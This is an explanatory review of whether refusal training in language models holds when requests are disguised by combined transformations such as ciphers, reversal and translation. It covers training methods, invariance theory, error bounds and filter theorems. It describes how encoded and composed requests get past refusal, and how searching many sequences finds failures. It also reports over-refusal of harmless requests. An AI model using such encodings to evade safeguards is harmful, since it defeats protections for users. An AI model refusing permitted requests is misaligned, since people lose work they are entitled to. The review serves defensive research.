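# Can refusal be trained to hold when a request's form is changed by combined transformations?

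## What it means for refusal to follow meaning and not form

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should follow the text it is given. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which is called pretraining, and then on much less data to make it behave as an assistant. Part of this later training teaches refusal, or declining requests that would help someone do harm.

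A user can ask for the same thing in English or Korean, in ordinary letters or a simple cipher, bluntly or indirectly, and can combine several of these changes. Whether the model makes the same decision each time depends on whether training taught it to recognise that kind of request or only what such requests usually look like.

### How models learn to refuse

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts together with the replies they want and adjust the model until those replies become more probable. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as a weighted sum:

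α × (loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless prompts paired with answers)

The loss is small when the model gives the wanted reply a high probability, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals get. A larger α favours safety but may make the model less useful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on experiments that Bianchi and colleagues published in 2023, reports that making refusal pairs about 5% of the training set is often enough for safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. Because many shallower rules would fit so few examples, the rule the model learns may not be about harm.

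In preference training, the model sees two replies to one prompt and learns to favour the better one. Early versions fitted a separate reward model to human comparisons and then optimised the language model against it, while the later Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from the pairs directly (*RISA*, 2026). The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical use, in which the developers of a small language model first tried human-written refusals as the preferred replies, then switched to refusals that the model itself produced under instruction. To reduce over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses pairs in which a helpful answer to a harmless prompt is preferred and a refusal is rejected.

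In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely while penalising too much drift from the starting model. Much therefore depends on what the grader rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes the older practice as teaching a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. It gives an example of this failing, in which two prompts sought exactly the same technical information in different words, and OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to h × s, where h is the reply's helpfulness and s its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. An unsafe reply therefore scores zero however helpful it is, and a curt refusal scores low because it is unhelpful.

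This has the model judge the content of its reply instead of the wording of the request, which should help when the wording misleads. The form of the request still matters, because the model must notice that what it is about to write would do harm.

### Transformations and how they combine

A *transformation* changes a text's form but leaves the request's meaning recoverable. Examples include translation, letter ciphers and rewording. In *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026), a prompt S has a safety label Y, and a transformation τ turns S into τ(S) without changing that label. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, start from the user's intent I. They write d(I) for the direct request and w(d(I)) for the same request inside a "wrapper" such as a translation or a role-play. In both accounts, the label depends on what the user asks for, not on how the request is worded.

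Real transformations meet this condition only approximately. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) had two annotators check 120 prompts that the team had converted from Modern Standard Arabic into four other forms, with 30 prompts per form. In Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters), 2 of the 30 had become invalid or changed meaning, as had 2 of the 30 in deliberately noisy Arabic. A model that judges such a prompt differently from the original is not necessarily wrong. Translation and rewording need these checks more than ciphers do, because a cipher can be undone exactly.

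A *composition* is two or more transformations applied in sequence, and its *depth* is the number applied. The order of the transformations sometimes matters. Shifting each letter of "cat" one place along the alphabet gives "dbu", and reversing that gives "ubd". Reversing first gives "tac", and shifting that also gives "ubd", so the order of these two makes no difference. Order does matter when hexadecimal encoding replaces the shift. This encoding writes each letter as the two-digit code that computers use for it, which is 63 for c, 61 for a and 74 for t. Reversing "cat" and then encoding it gives 746163. Encoding first and then reversing gives 471636, because the reversal flips the digits inside each code as well as the order of the codes. A reader who wants to recover the word must therefore undo the steps in the right order.

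The number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. Ten transformations, used without repetition, give 10 sequences of length one, 10 × 9 = 90 of length two and 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 of length three, or 820 in all. A developer who trained on each transformation alone and on half of the ordered pairs would cover 55 of them, under 7%. These counts are somewhat rough. Some sequences produce the same text, as the shift and the reversal do in either order, so there are fewer distinct forms than sequences. But most transformations have variants, which add far more forms than the duplicates remove. A shift can move letters by 1 to 25 places, and translation has thousands of possible target languages. No training set can list every composition, so protection against most of them has to come from generalization.

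Developers usually try to make refusal follow meaning through *augmentation*, which adds transformed copies of training examples to the training data with their labels unchanged. For example, a refused request might be added again with its letters reversed, still paired with a refusal. The aim is *invariance* under a transformation τ, which means that f(τ(x)) = f(x) for any input x, where f(x) is the model's decision on x. If the transformations form a mathematical group, all the versions of one input make up its orbit, and much of the theory is based on averaging over orbits. A *held-out composition* is a combination of transformations that is absent from the training data, even if each transformation in it appears there.

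### The diagnosis of 2023

Refusal might fail to carry over from one form to another because of what Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining uses far more text, and far more varied text, than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. For example, it may learn to read an unusual notation from examples on the web, while every request it learned to refuse was in ordinary prose. It can then understand a request in that notation without having learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues tested the leading models of the time and found that altered requests got past refusal more often than plain ones, and that combinations of alterations did so most often.

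Wei and colleagues reasoned that a request in a form a model cannot read poses little danger, because the model cannot carry it out either. As models improve with scale, they can read more forms and more combinations of forms, but refusal improves only as far as safety training reaches. The researchers therefore expected a "combinatorially growing attack surface" and argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they called safety-capability parity.

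The diagnosis was a hypothesis with indirect support, because the developers had not published their training data and nobody outside could confirm which forms the safety training had left out. Wei and colleagues also described a second cause of failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its safety training. A failure on an altered request can come from either cause or both, and refusal rates alone are not enough to tell them apart.

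One of their observations suggests that training can also make a model refuse a particular form of request even when the request is harmless. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request framed as role-play, apparently because Anthropic had trained against that framing, but it also refused a harmless control request framed the same way.

Models have changed a great deal since then. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also no longer relies on trained refusal alone. It uses classifiers to watch for abuse and reviews activity later. But refusal is still uneven. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of many models across safety and security tests, likens current alignment methods to overfitting, in which a system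 does well on cases like its training examples and poorly on others. In its tests of resistance to attempts to bypass refusal, scores differed by 47 points between categories. This finding concerns unfamiliar risks in general and does not isolate changes of form, let alone combinations of them, but it fits the pattern that Wei and colleagues described.

### Why giving the same answer is not enough

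Invariance to changes in form is too weak a goal for refusal training. A model that refuses every request satisfies f(τ(x)) = f(x) for every input and transformation, and so does a model that answers every request, but neither needs to recognise what a request means.

The same gap appears in the mathematics of training. Part of Wu and colleagues' method gives each version of a request a score, which is positive when the model leans towards refusing and negative when it leans towards answering. The method then penalises the variance of the scores within a group of versions. This penalty is zero whenever all the versions get the same score, whether the model leans towards refusing or answering. Wu and colleagues therefore add a term that pushes the group's average up for harmful requests and down for harmless ones, because "consistency alone does not specify which decision an intent group should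 receive."

Models do drift towards refusing everything when nothing opposes it. As a diagnostic, Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned five Arabic-capable models on refusals only. Refusal of harmful prompts reached its ceiling within a few steps. Refusal of harmless prompts followed, passing 80% by the tenth training step in three of the models and by the thirtieth in the other two. Similar over-refusal can go unnoticed when a defence is tested only on harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two defences that performed equally well on a standard set of such requests. On 1,000 prompts that sound toxic but are harmless, one defence refused 66% and the other almost all, while the undefended model refused 53%. The prompts were chosen because aligned models tend to refuse them, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to everyday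 use, but the comparison shows that defences with equal scores on harmful requests can differ widely on harmless ones.

Augmentation can make matters worse if it transforms only harmful requests. If every reversed text in the training data carries a harmful request, the rule "refuse reversed text" fits the data as well as "refuse harmful requests" and is much easier to learn. Transforming harmless requests in the same way removes that shortcut, because the form no longer predicts whether the model should refuse.

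Measurement has to include both sides too. The *harm gap* is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones, in the same form:

Δ = r(harmful) − r(harmless)

The formula comes from *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), and Zbib and colleagues use the same difference, written H − B. A gap of 1 means that the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, while a gap of 0 means that it refuses both at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues pair harmful and harmless requests by theme, so a question about committing fraud, for instance, would be paired with one about how banks detect it. If the harmless questions were unrelated, a model could have a large gap just by reacting to the topic.

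Here is an invented case, with 100 harmful and 100 matched harmless requests in each form.

| Model and form | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, plain text | 95 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Model A, reversed text | 98 | 96 | 0.02 |
| Model B, plain text | 90 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Model B, reversed text | 84 | 10 | 0.74 |

When text is reversed, model A no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The loss from plain to reversed text is 0.88 for model A and 0.11 for model B. A test that sent only harmful requests would miss this. It would rank model A above model B on reversed text, 98 to 84, and show model A doing slightly better than it did on plain text. In one released model that Zhang and colleagues tested, the gap similarly fell from 0.82 in plain text to exactly zero under an encoding.

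Refusing every request written in cipher may well be the right policy for some ciphers, since few honest users write that way, though Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. It would be a poor policy for translation or rewording, which ordinary users need. A developer could also refuse all ciphered requests with a simple filter that detects ciphers, so blanket refusal is no evidence that the model has understood a request.

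The harm gap also has limits. Refusal rates of 95% and 25% give the same gap as 75% and 5%, but a hospital and a games company might choose differently between them, so reports should give both rates alongside the gap. Replies that fall short of a refusal are also not always harmful. Zbib and colleagues report that annotators read 44 replies that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts and judged 25 of them harmful or enabling. The rest were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections. Because OpenAI and others now train models to give safe partial answers, refusal is a less complete measure of a model's safety than it once was.

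Developers publish results on both harmful and benign requests when the requests are ordinary ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests and refusals of 0% of benign ones, across seven languages and without a system prompt. The difference between these figures is not quite a harm gap, because the first also counts safe replies that are not refusals. Both figures are averages pooled across languages, so they cannot show whether one language does worse than the rest.

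The model must also be able to read the transformed request. *Decode ability* is how often a model can recover the original text from its transformed version. If a model cannot read a form at all, its refusals reflect the unreadable text rather than a judgement about the request, and Zhang and colleagues leave the harm gap undefined in that case. Decode ability has to be measured on the composition itself, because a model that can undo a reversal and a shift separately may still fail when they are combined.

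Refusal follows meaning if the model refuses harmful requests and answers matched harmless ones under held-out compositions of transformations that it can decode.

### Three claims that are easily confused

A developer who reports that training made refusal robust to transformations may mean any of three things. For example, a model's refusal training might have included plain text, reversed text and text with shifted letters, but no text with both changes.

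*Robustness to trained transformations* means that the model correctly judges new requests written in a form it was trained on, either reversed text or shifted text. Ordinary learning from examples can achieve this, and success shows only that the model has not memorised particular prompts.

*Robustness to new single transformations* means that the model also judges requests correctly in a form that its refusal training didn't include, such as hexadecimal. Much of the evidence that authors present as generalization is of this kind. Wu and colleagues train on seven wrapper families and test on 15 attack families not used in training. Zbib and colleagues train on harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and test in Arabizi. Refusal of harmful Arabizi prompts rose in all five models but stayed below 90% in every one.

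*Robustness to new compositions* means that the model judges correctly when a text is both reversed and shifted, although it was trained on each change only separately. Neither of the other two abilities guarantees this one. A model might handle any single change, familiar or not, and still fail when it has to undo two. Conversely, a model might learn to undo any combination of reversals and shifts but still fail on requests written in hexadecimal. Good results on unseen attacks therefore don't show that a model is robust to new compositions, unless the attacks include combinations of forms from the training set and the results for these are reported separately.

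A test on held-out compositions can fail to measure generalization if they produce the same text as compositions used in training. For example, if the training included "reverse, then shift", testing on "shift, then reverse" would give the model nothing new, because both orders turn "cat" into "ubd". Swapping the order of reversal and hexadecimal encoding, however, would produce text that the model had not seen. A model trained on pairs of transformations may succeed on new pairs and fail on sequences of three, so a result at one depth supports a claim about that depth only.

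## What theory says training on transformed examples can guarantee

Any guarantee about compositions missing from the training data has to come from the structure of the transformations or from how a network learns. Theorists have mostly studied transformations that form a mathematical group.

### Groups, orbits and averages

A set of transformations is a *group* if it includes doing nothing, if for every transformation it also includes a transformation that undoes it, and if applying one after another always gives a transformation in the set. The 26 ways of shifting letters along the alphabet, including the shift by zero, are a group. For example, a shift by 3 followed by a shift by 5 is a shift by 8, and a shift by 23 undoes a shift by 3. Adding reversal of the text makes a group of 52, since each shift can be applied with or without reversal.

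The orbit of "cat" therefore has 52 versions, but the orbit of a palindrome such as "level" has only 26, because reversing it changes nothing. Applying any number of shifts and reversals to a word gives one of the versions in its orbit.

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, worked out what augmentation achieves when the transformations are a group. They take some function f of the data, such as a model's loss on one example, and define its orbit average:

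f̄(x) = the average of f(gx) over every g in the group

Suppose that the data distribution is invariant, meaning that transforming the data leaves every probability unchanged, so a text is exactly as common reversed as plain. Then f̄ has the same mean as f, and the variance of f splits into two parts:

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + average over X of [variance of f(gX) over g]

The f̄ term is the variance across orbits, which arises because some requests are harder than others. The remaining term is the variance within orbits, which arises because the same request is harder in some forms than in others. Orbit averaging removes this second term.

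For example, suppose two requests are equally common, and each appears plain half the time and reversed half the time. The model's losses are 0.1 and 0.5 on the two forms of one request, and 0.3 and 0.9 on the two forms of the other. The variance of these four numbers is 0.0875. Averaging within each request's orbit gives 0.3 and 0.6, which have a variance of 0.0225, so averaging removes the 0.065 that came from differences in form.

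*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) applies this result to the loss that training minimises and to its gradient, which is used to adjust the model. With augmentation, both depend less on which forms of each example the developer happened to collect, so the same number of examples gives steadier estimates of them.

Refusal training usually doesn't meet this theorem's conditions. The average is over the whole group, and in Chen and colleagues' version of training, each step draws a transformation at random from that group, so compositions are in the training data from the start. A developer who trains on plain text, on each shift alone and on reversal alone has covered 27 of the 52 versions. The other 25 are held-out compositions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

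The data are not invariant either, because people write far more plain text than reversed text. Chen and colleagues show that when invariance holds only approximately, averaging still lowers the variance but introduces a bias, which can grow with the distance between the original and transformed data, so augmentation may do more harm than good. A developer who wants the model to do equally well on every form, rather than on ordinary traffic, could weight all forms equally. This makes the distribution invariant by construction, but the result then describes performance on that artificial mixture, not on the requests users send.

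### From lower variance to invariance

Even where the theorem applies, it concerns how well training estimates an average loss. A model can have a low average loss without treating all versions of an input alike, and Lyle and colleagues point out that augmentation doesn't in general produce an invariant function.

They prove one exception, for a linear model with a strictly convex loss and transformations that act linearly on the input. Such a loss has only one best set of weights. Transforming those weights by any member of the group gives an equally good set, which must therefore be the same set, so the model is invariant on every input. This argument fails for deep networks because they have many equally good sets of weights.

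Lyle and colleagues demonstrated the failure with two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They trained networks on one set, augmented with quarter-turn rotations, and measured how much the predictions varied across the rotations of each image. The variation became small on new images of the kind used in training. But as the predictions of the network trained on digits varied less across rotations of digits, they varied more across rotations of clothing, so what it had learned about rotation was mostly specific to digits.

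Other experiments on images had mixed results. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that augmentation made networks invariant mainly for images prepared in the same way as the training images. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) reports that networks trained with augmentation classified transformed images accurately, but the raw scores behind their decisions still changed with the transformation. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports that networks trained with rotations kept some of their invariance on unfamiliar kinds of image, though less than networks with the symmetry built in. Learned invariance can therefore carry over to new inputs, but the training objective does not ensure it.

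Training on transformed examples can guarantee invariance at every input under demanding conditions. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) studies ensembles, which average the predictions of many networks trained from different random starting points. If the networks are infinitely wide and the training data contain every version of every example under a finite group of transformations, the ensemble's average prediction is invariant at every input, including inputs unlike anything in the data, although the individual networks' predictions are not. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of ordinary size trained on randomly drawn transformations, if the architecture and the distribution of starting weights respect the symmetry.

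This theorem is of limited help for refusal because a deployed language model is usually one network rather than an ensemble, and the theorem requires the training data to include the combined transformations. Gerken and Kessel's ensemble is also invariant before training, when it has learned nothing, so invariance is not evidence of good judgement.

Developers can also obtain exact invariance by running one model on every version of an input and averaging its outputs. This takes one run for each transformation in the group, so shifts and reversal alone would require 52 runs per request. Canonicalisation, which converts every input to one standard form before judging it, avoids most of those runs if the conversion is reliable.

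### Why single transformations do not settle compositions

Suppose a model's judgement f is invariant to reversal, written g, and to a letter shift, written h, at every possible input:

f(gx) = f(x) and f(hx) = f(x), for all x

Then it is also invariant to the two together. Let p be a plain text. Since the equation for h holds at every input, it holds when x is the reversed text gp, which gives

f(h(gp)) = f(gp) = f(p)

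The same step works for a third transformation and a fourth, so invariance to each transformation at every input implies invariance to their compositions at any depth. The transformations don't have to form a group for this to hold.

Training on single transformations provides much less than this. Its examples encourage f(gp) = f(p) and f(hp) = f(p), where p is always plain text. Invariance to the composition also requires f(h(gp)) = f(gp), which means that shifting an already reversed text must leave f unchanged. No example in the training set directly encourages this.

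Two hypothetical models could both handle each transformation alone perfectly, even on requests they have never seen, and still behave in opposite ways when transformations are combined. The first has a separate rule for each form it was trained on, so it refuses harmful requests in plain, reversed or shifted text and answers everything else. The second undoes whatever changes it finds, one at a time, and judges the resulting plain text. On text that is both reversed and shifted, the first answers every harmful request and the second refuses them all. More training requests in the same three forms would never distinguish the two models.

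Training on pairs of transformations doesn't guarantee that refusal will hold when three are combined. Training on triples leaves the same gap for combinations of four, and so on, unless the set of forms is finite and the developer covers all of it, as is possible with the 52 versions produced by letter shifts and reversal. Otherwise, many rules fit the training data, and whether the model handles combinations it wasn't trained on depends on which rule it learns.

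### How errors add up over several steps

Real models are never perfectly invariant, but the argument has a version for models that are nearly so. Start with a plain text x₀ and apply d transformations in turn to get x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_d. Let εᵢ be the chance that the judgement changes at step i, meaning that f(xᵢ) differs from f(xᵢ₋₁). Then

P(f(x_d) ≠ f(x₀)) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_d

If the judgement on the final text differs from the judgement on the plain text, it must have changed at one or more steps. The chance of at least one change is no greater than the sum of the chances at each step, whether or not errors at different steps are related. With a 2% chance of change per step and three steps, the final judgement therefore differs from the original at most 6% of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one change would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The final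 judgement may differ less often than that, because a second change can cancel the first.

However, each εᵢ refers to the texts that arise at that step. ε₁ is the chance that the judgement changes when the first transformation acts on plain text, which is what a test of single transformations measures. ε₂ is the chance that it changes when the second transformation acts on text that already has one change, and ε₃ is the same for the third transformation and text that already has two. If a developer has measured only ε₁, at 2%, the other two could each be as high as 100%. The bound is then 202%, which rules out nothing. The model with separate rules fits this case because its judgement is stable at the first step and collapses at the second.

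Each transformation scored 2% on plain text. Using 2% for all three steps assumes that the later transformations score the same on text that has already been transformed, which is what needs to be tested. To measure those later steps, the developer has to run the model on composed texts, and could then compare the last text with the first directly. The bound is mainly useful for identifying which measurements are missing.

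Even when all three rates are measured, the bound limits only how often a model's judgement changes, so a model that misjudges 5% of plain requests could misjudge up to 11% at depth three. The bound also has to hold for harmful and harmless requests separately. Each refusal rate then moves by at most 6 percentage points, and a harm gap of 0.90 in plain text can't fall below 0.78. A pooled rate can't guarantee this, because if 1% of requests are harmful, a model could change its judgement on every one of them and still have a pooled rate of only 1%.

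The bound also applies only to a sequence of transformations chosen without regard to how the model responds. A person who tries many sequences and keeps the one that works is much more likely to succeed. Adding up a 6% bound over the 720 three-step sequences that ten transformations allow gives far more than 100%, so a low average rate of change doesn't show that a request is safe against someone searching for a failure.

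### Where text departs from the group picture

Hexadecimal encoding does not belong to any group of transformations on texts. Its output contains only digits and the letters a to f, so most texts are not valid hexadecimal and can't be decoded. Each application also doubles the text's length, so repeating it never returns the original text. The set of forms is therefore infinite, and no developer can average over all of them. The argument about compositions still holds because it doesn't require a group.

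Some transformations lose information, which limits what any training can achieve. Removing the vowels, for example, turns "cat", "cot" and "cut" into "ct". If a harmful request and a harmless one become the same string, a model that reads only that string cannot judge them differently. To be invariant to the transformation, the model would have to judge the two original requests alike too, and so misjudge one of them. Readers can usually recover the vowels in ordinary sentences from context, but a second lossy step removes some of that context as well.

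Some transformations change a text's meaning, which makes its original label wrong. Zbib and colleagues found that conversion to Arabizi spoiled 2 texts in 30. If each step of a three-step composition spoiled texts at that rate, adding the chances as before shows that the developer could no longer trust the labels of up to 20% of texts. Training on those texts would teach the model some wrong answers.

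A cipher can preserve all the information in a request and still be unreadable to a particular model. That model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones when they are enciphered, so it can only refuse both or answer both. Models usually get worse at decoding as more transformations are combined, so beyond some number of transformations, which varies by model, refusal cannot depend on a request's meaning regardless of its form.

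### What a network's way of learning can add

A network might learn a general rule from incomplete data even without a guarantee that it will. Much of the theory on this uses kernel models, which compute the output for a new input by multiplying its similarity to each training example by a learned weight and adding up the results. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel models during training, so these simpler models are a useful guide.

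In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits rotated to eight angles. They included all eight angles for nine of the digits but left out the upright position for the tenth. A network that had learned what rotation does could have recognized the tenth digit upright. Three common architectures did well on ordinary test images but much worse on the missing upright digit. Using more angles helped, but training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't.

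Perin and Deny's kernel theory explains both results. The networks succeed when the classes are far apart and the neighbouring versions of each example are close together, so that the missing version lies between versions the network was trained on. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built into them.

If this carried over to text, rewording should be easier to learn than ciphers, because small changes of wording produce a chain of similar texts, while shifting the alphabet by even one place changes every letter. But the comparison is loose, because Perin and Deny left out one position for one class and kept it for the others, whereas a held-out composition is missing for both harmful and harmless requests. They also trained their networks from scratch, and a language model may have learned to read a cipher before refusal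 training begins.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, address new combinations directly. They consider kernel models whose inputs have separate components, and assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. They prove that such a model can respond to a new input only by adding up values for the components, and for the combinations of components, that it saw in training. For a pair (z₁, z₂) in the training data, the output is

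f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

where f₁₂ lets the model memorise an arbitrary answer for that particular pair. For a new pair, the output is just f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

According to the theorem, such a model could in principle generalise when the task is adding hidden numbers, but not when it is recognising that two items belong to the same group. Suppose that A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and that the pairs the model must judge were absent from its training. Scoring A with C above A with F requires f₂(C) to be greater than f₂(F), but scoring D with F above D with C requires the reverse, so the model can't do both.

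Even on a task of the possible kind, the model may get the size of the answer wrong. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, each item stands for a number from −4 to 4, and the model learns to add pairs in which at least one item is zero. Its output for a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of values for which the training set includes every pairing, and S measures how strongly the model represents single items as opposed to whole pairs. With p = 1 and S = 0.4, m is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so the model gives 2 for a new pair whose true sum is 3. The model has learned part of each training answer as specific to that pair, so that part is missing for a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. Broader training reduces it, and with p = 3 the model would give about 2.6.

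Refusal looks like a task where generalizing to combined changes is possible. Take the components to be a request's content, whether its text is reversed, and whether its text is shifted. The correct judgement depends only on the content, so a model could give both changes of form a value of zero, but it may not learn to. Suppose that it refuses when the total is above zero, that a harmless request contributes −1, and that training has given each change of form a value of +0.6 because most transformed examples were harmful. A harmless request scores −0.4 when its text is either reversed or shifted, and the model correctly answers it. With both changes it scores +0.2, and the model refuses. If each change had a value of −0.6 instead, and a harmful request contributed +1, the model would refuse the harmful request after either change alone but answer it after both.

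Lippl and Stachenfeld found a related failure, which they call shortcut bias. In one task, an extra component indicated which of two features to use. In the hardest version, that component alone predicted the right answer for two thirds of the training examples. Image networks trained on this version relied on the component and did worse than chance on new combinations. They beat chance in easier versions, where the shortcut was weaker. This is another reason to transform harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

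The theory assumes a representation in which content and form are already separate, which leaves out a large part of the problem. A ciphered request shares almost no visible features with the plain one, so a language model has to compute that separation itself. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested their predictions on image-classifying networks, not large language models, and they note that other ways of learning could escape the limits they prove. Their result therefore identifies two ways refusal could fail on new compositions after succeeding on every part, but it doesn't show that refusal must fail.

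### What the theorems on filters rule out

Other results concern filters, separate programs that read requests before the model does, or replies before the user does, and block what they judge harmful. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues prove two limits on filters that judge text by its meaning. One applies to text that describes computer programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort every possible program by what it does.

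The other result applies to replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes, and that the user may know how to reverse a transformation that the filter doesn't know. It also treats a coded version of a forbidden text as forbidden whenever the recipient can decode it. Under these assumptions, a consistent filter must permit every reply or none, since any reply might be a forbidden one in code.

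This conclusion depends heavily on the word "might". A weather report counts as forbidden if the recipient could conceivably have a key that turns it into something forbidden. That assumption fails if the filter also reads the user's instructions, because it may then be able to identify which transformation the model used. Glukhov and colleagues state that the result doesn't extend to filters on requests, although they add that Rice's theorem applies again when instructions are written as programs. A later version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), covers only mechanisms other than the language model itself.

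*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an error-free filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If replies have a maximum length and the forbidden set is fixed, that set is finite and an exact filter exists, though it may be very hard to build. This does not contradict Glukhov and colleagues, for whom the forbidden set depends on what each recipient can decode. Amer and colleagues also stress that their impossibility result puts no minimum on a filter's average error. A filter could be wrong about infinitely many texts that almost never appear in ordinary use, but a low average error offers little protection against an adversary who chooses the texts.

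In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a filter on requests that runs much faster than the model, has no access to the model's weights, and must let nearly all harmless requests through. They show that for some models and harmful requests, no such filter can tell the harmful requests from harmless ones. They assume that harmless requests are varied and that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are a cryptographic way to lock a message quickly so that nobody can open it without a set amount of computation.

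The theorem proves only that some such models exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that the one in their proof may seem contrived. They answer that a filter designed without knowledge of a model's internals ought to work for any model. They also defend the assumption that the filter is weaker than the model. A filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and developers would then have to make sure that the filter itself behaved well.

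The theorem on request filters doesn't apply to a model that decodes a request and then judges the plain text. Such a model has as much computing time to judge the request as to act on it, so if it can recover the text to comply, it can also do so to refuse. Wei and colleagues called for this kind of parity between safety and capability. Glukhov and colleagues' result on coded replies doesn't apply either, as long as the model judges its reply before encoding it, because the reply is still in plain text.

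Rice's theorem also limits how well any algorithm can judge what unfamiliar programs do, and Amer and colleagues note that this includes filters that are themselves language models. It hardly matters for reading simple ciphers, because undoing a reversal or a letter shift is an easy computation. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove another limit, on filtering replies, that holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. It applies when working out the harm takes far more computation than the filter has, as it might with the long-run effects of a business plan. A second copy of the model that read only the finished reply would face the same limit.

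These exemptions depend on when the model decides whether to refuse. If it decides to answer before it has finished decoding the request, the decision is based on a quick reading of the text, and its refusal has the same disadvantage as a filter that runs faster than the model.

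## Image classifiers trained on single distortions and tested on combinations

An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "dog" or "truck". Blurring a picture, rotating it or adding noise changes its form but usually not its category, much as a cipher changes a request's form but not its meaning.

Image classification is a cleaner test of composition than refusal is. Researchers write the distortions themselves, so they can generate any combination in any order. The labels are nearly certain, because a blurred dog is still a dog, while people can disagree about whether a request is harmful. Researchers also often train these networks from random weights, so they know every distortion used in training. They can't know this about a language model trained on much of the web.

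### One kind of noise does not prepare a network for another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Networks trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion. On other distortions, they sometimes did slightly better than a network trained on ordinary pictures and sometimes did worse.

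The clearest failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and uniform noise changes every pixel's brightness by a random amount. A network trained on either kind scored close to chance on the other. Training on more distortions barely helped. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on all the distortions except one kind of noise. Each reached high accuracy on the distortions it was trained on but only 11 to 14% on the noise left out, compared with above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

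The pictures therefore contained enough information to be classified, and the networks had failed to learn a general way of ignoring noise. People in the same study handled nearly all the distortions better than standard networks, including many that they had never seen.

These are failures on new single distortions. A fair test of composition has to use distortions that the network already handles one at a time.

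### Six distortions and 160 combinations

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean pictures and on six distortions applied separately: changed contrast, blur, impulse noise (random pixels replaced), inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl. They then tested the networks on all 30 ordered pairs of distortions, 40 sequences of three, and 30 sequences each of four, five and six. These 160 combinations were about 8% of the 1,950 possible ordered sequences of two or more distortions, but they included every possible set in at least one order.

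They repeated the experiment on three collections of images: handwritten characters in 47 classes (where guessing would be right about 2% of the time), small photographs in 10 classes (about 10%), and the faces of 388 people (about 0.3%). On each collection, they compared three ways of training.

Ordinary training minimises the classification loss over clean and distorted pictures together. Contrastive training adds a second loss that rewards invariance. For picture i under two distortions r and s, this loss is

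ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢʳ, zᵢˢ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢʳ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here z stands for the activations in the network's next-to-last layer, sim measures how similar two sets of activations are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all versions of the other pictures in the batch. The loss is small when two versions of one picture produce similar activations and versions of different pictures don't. Every picture was available in all seven forms, which is close to the best possible setting for learning invariance.

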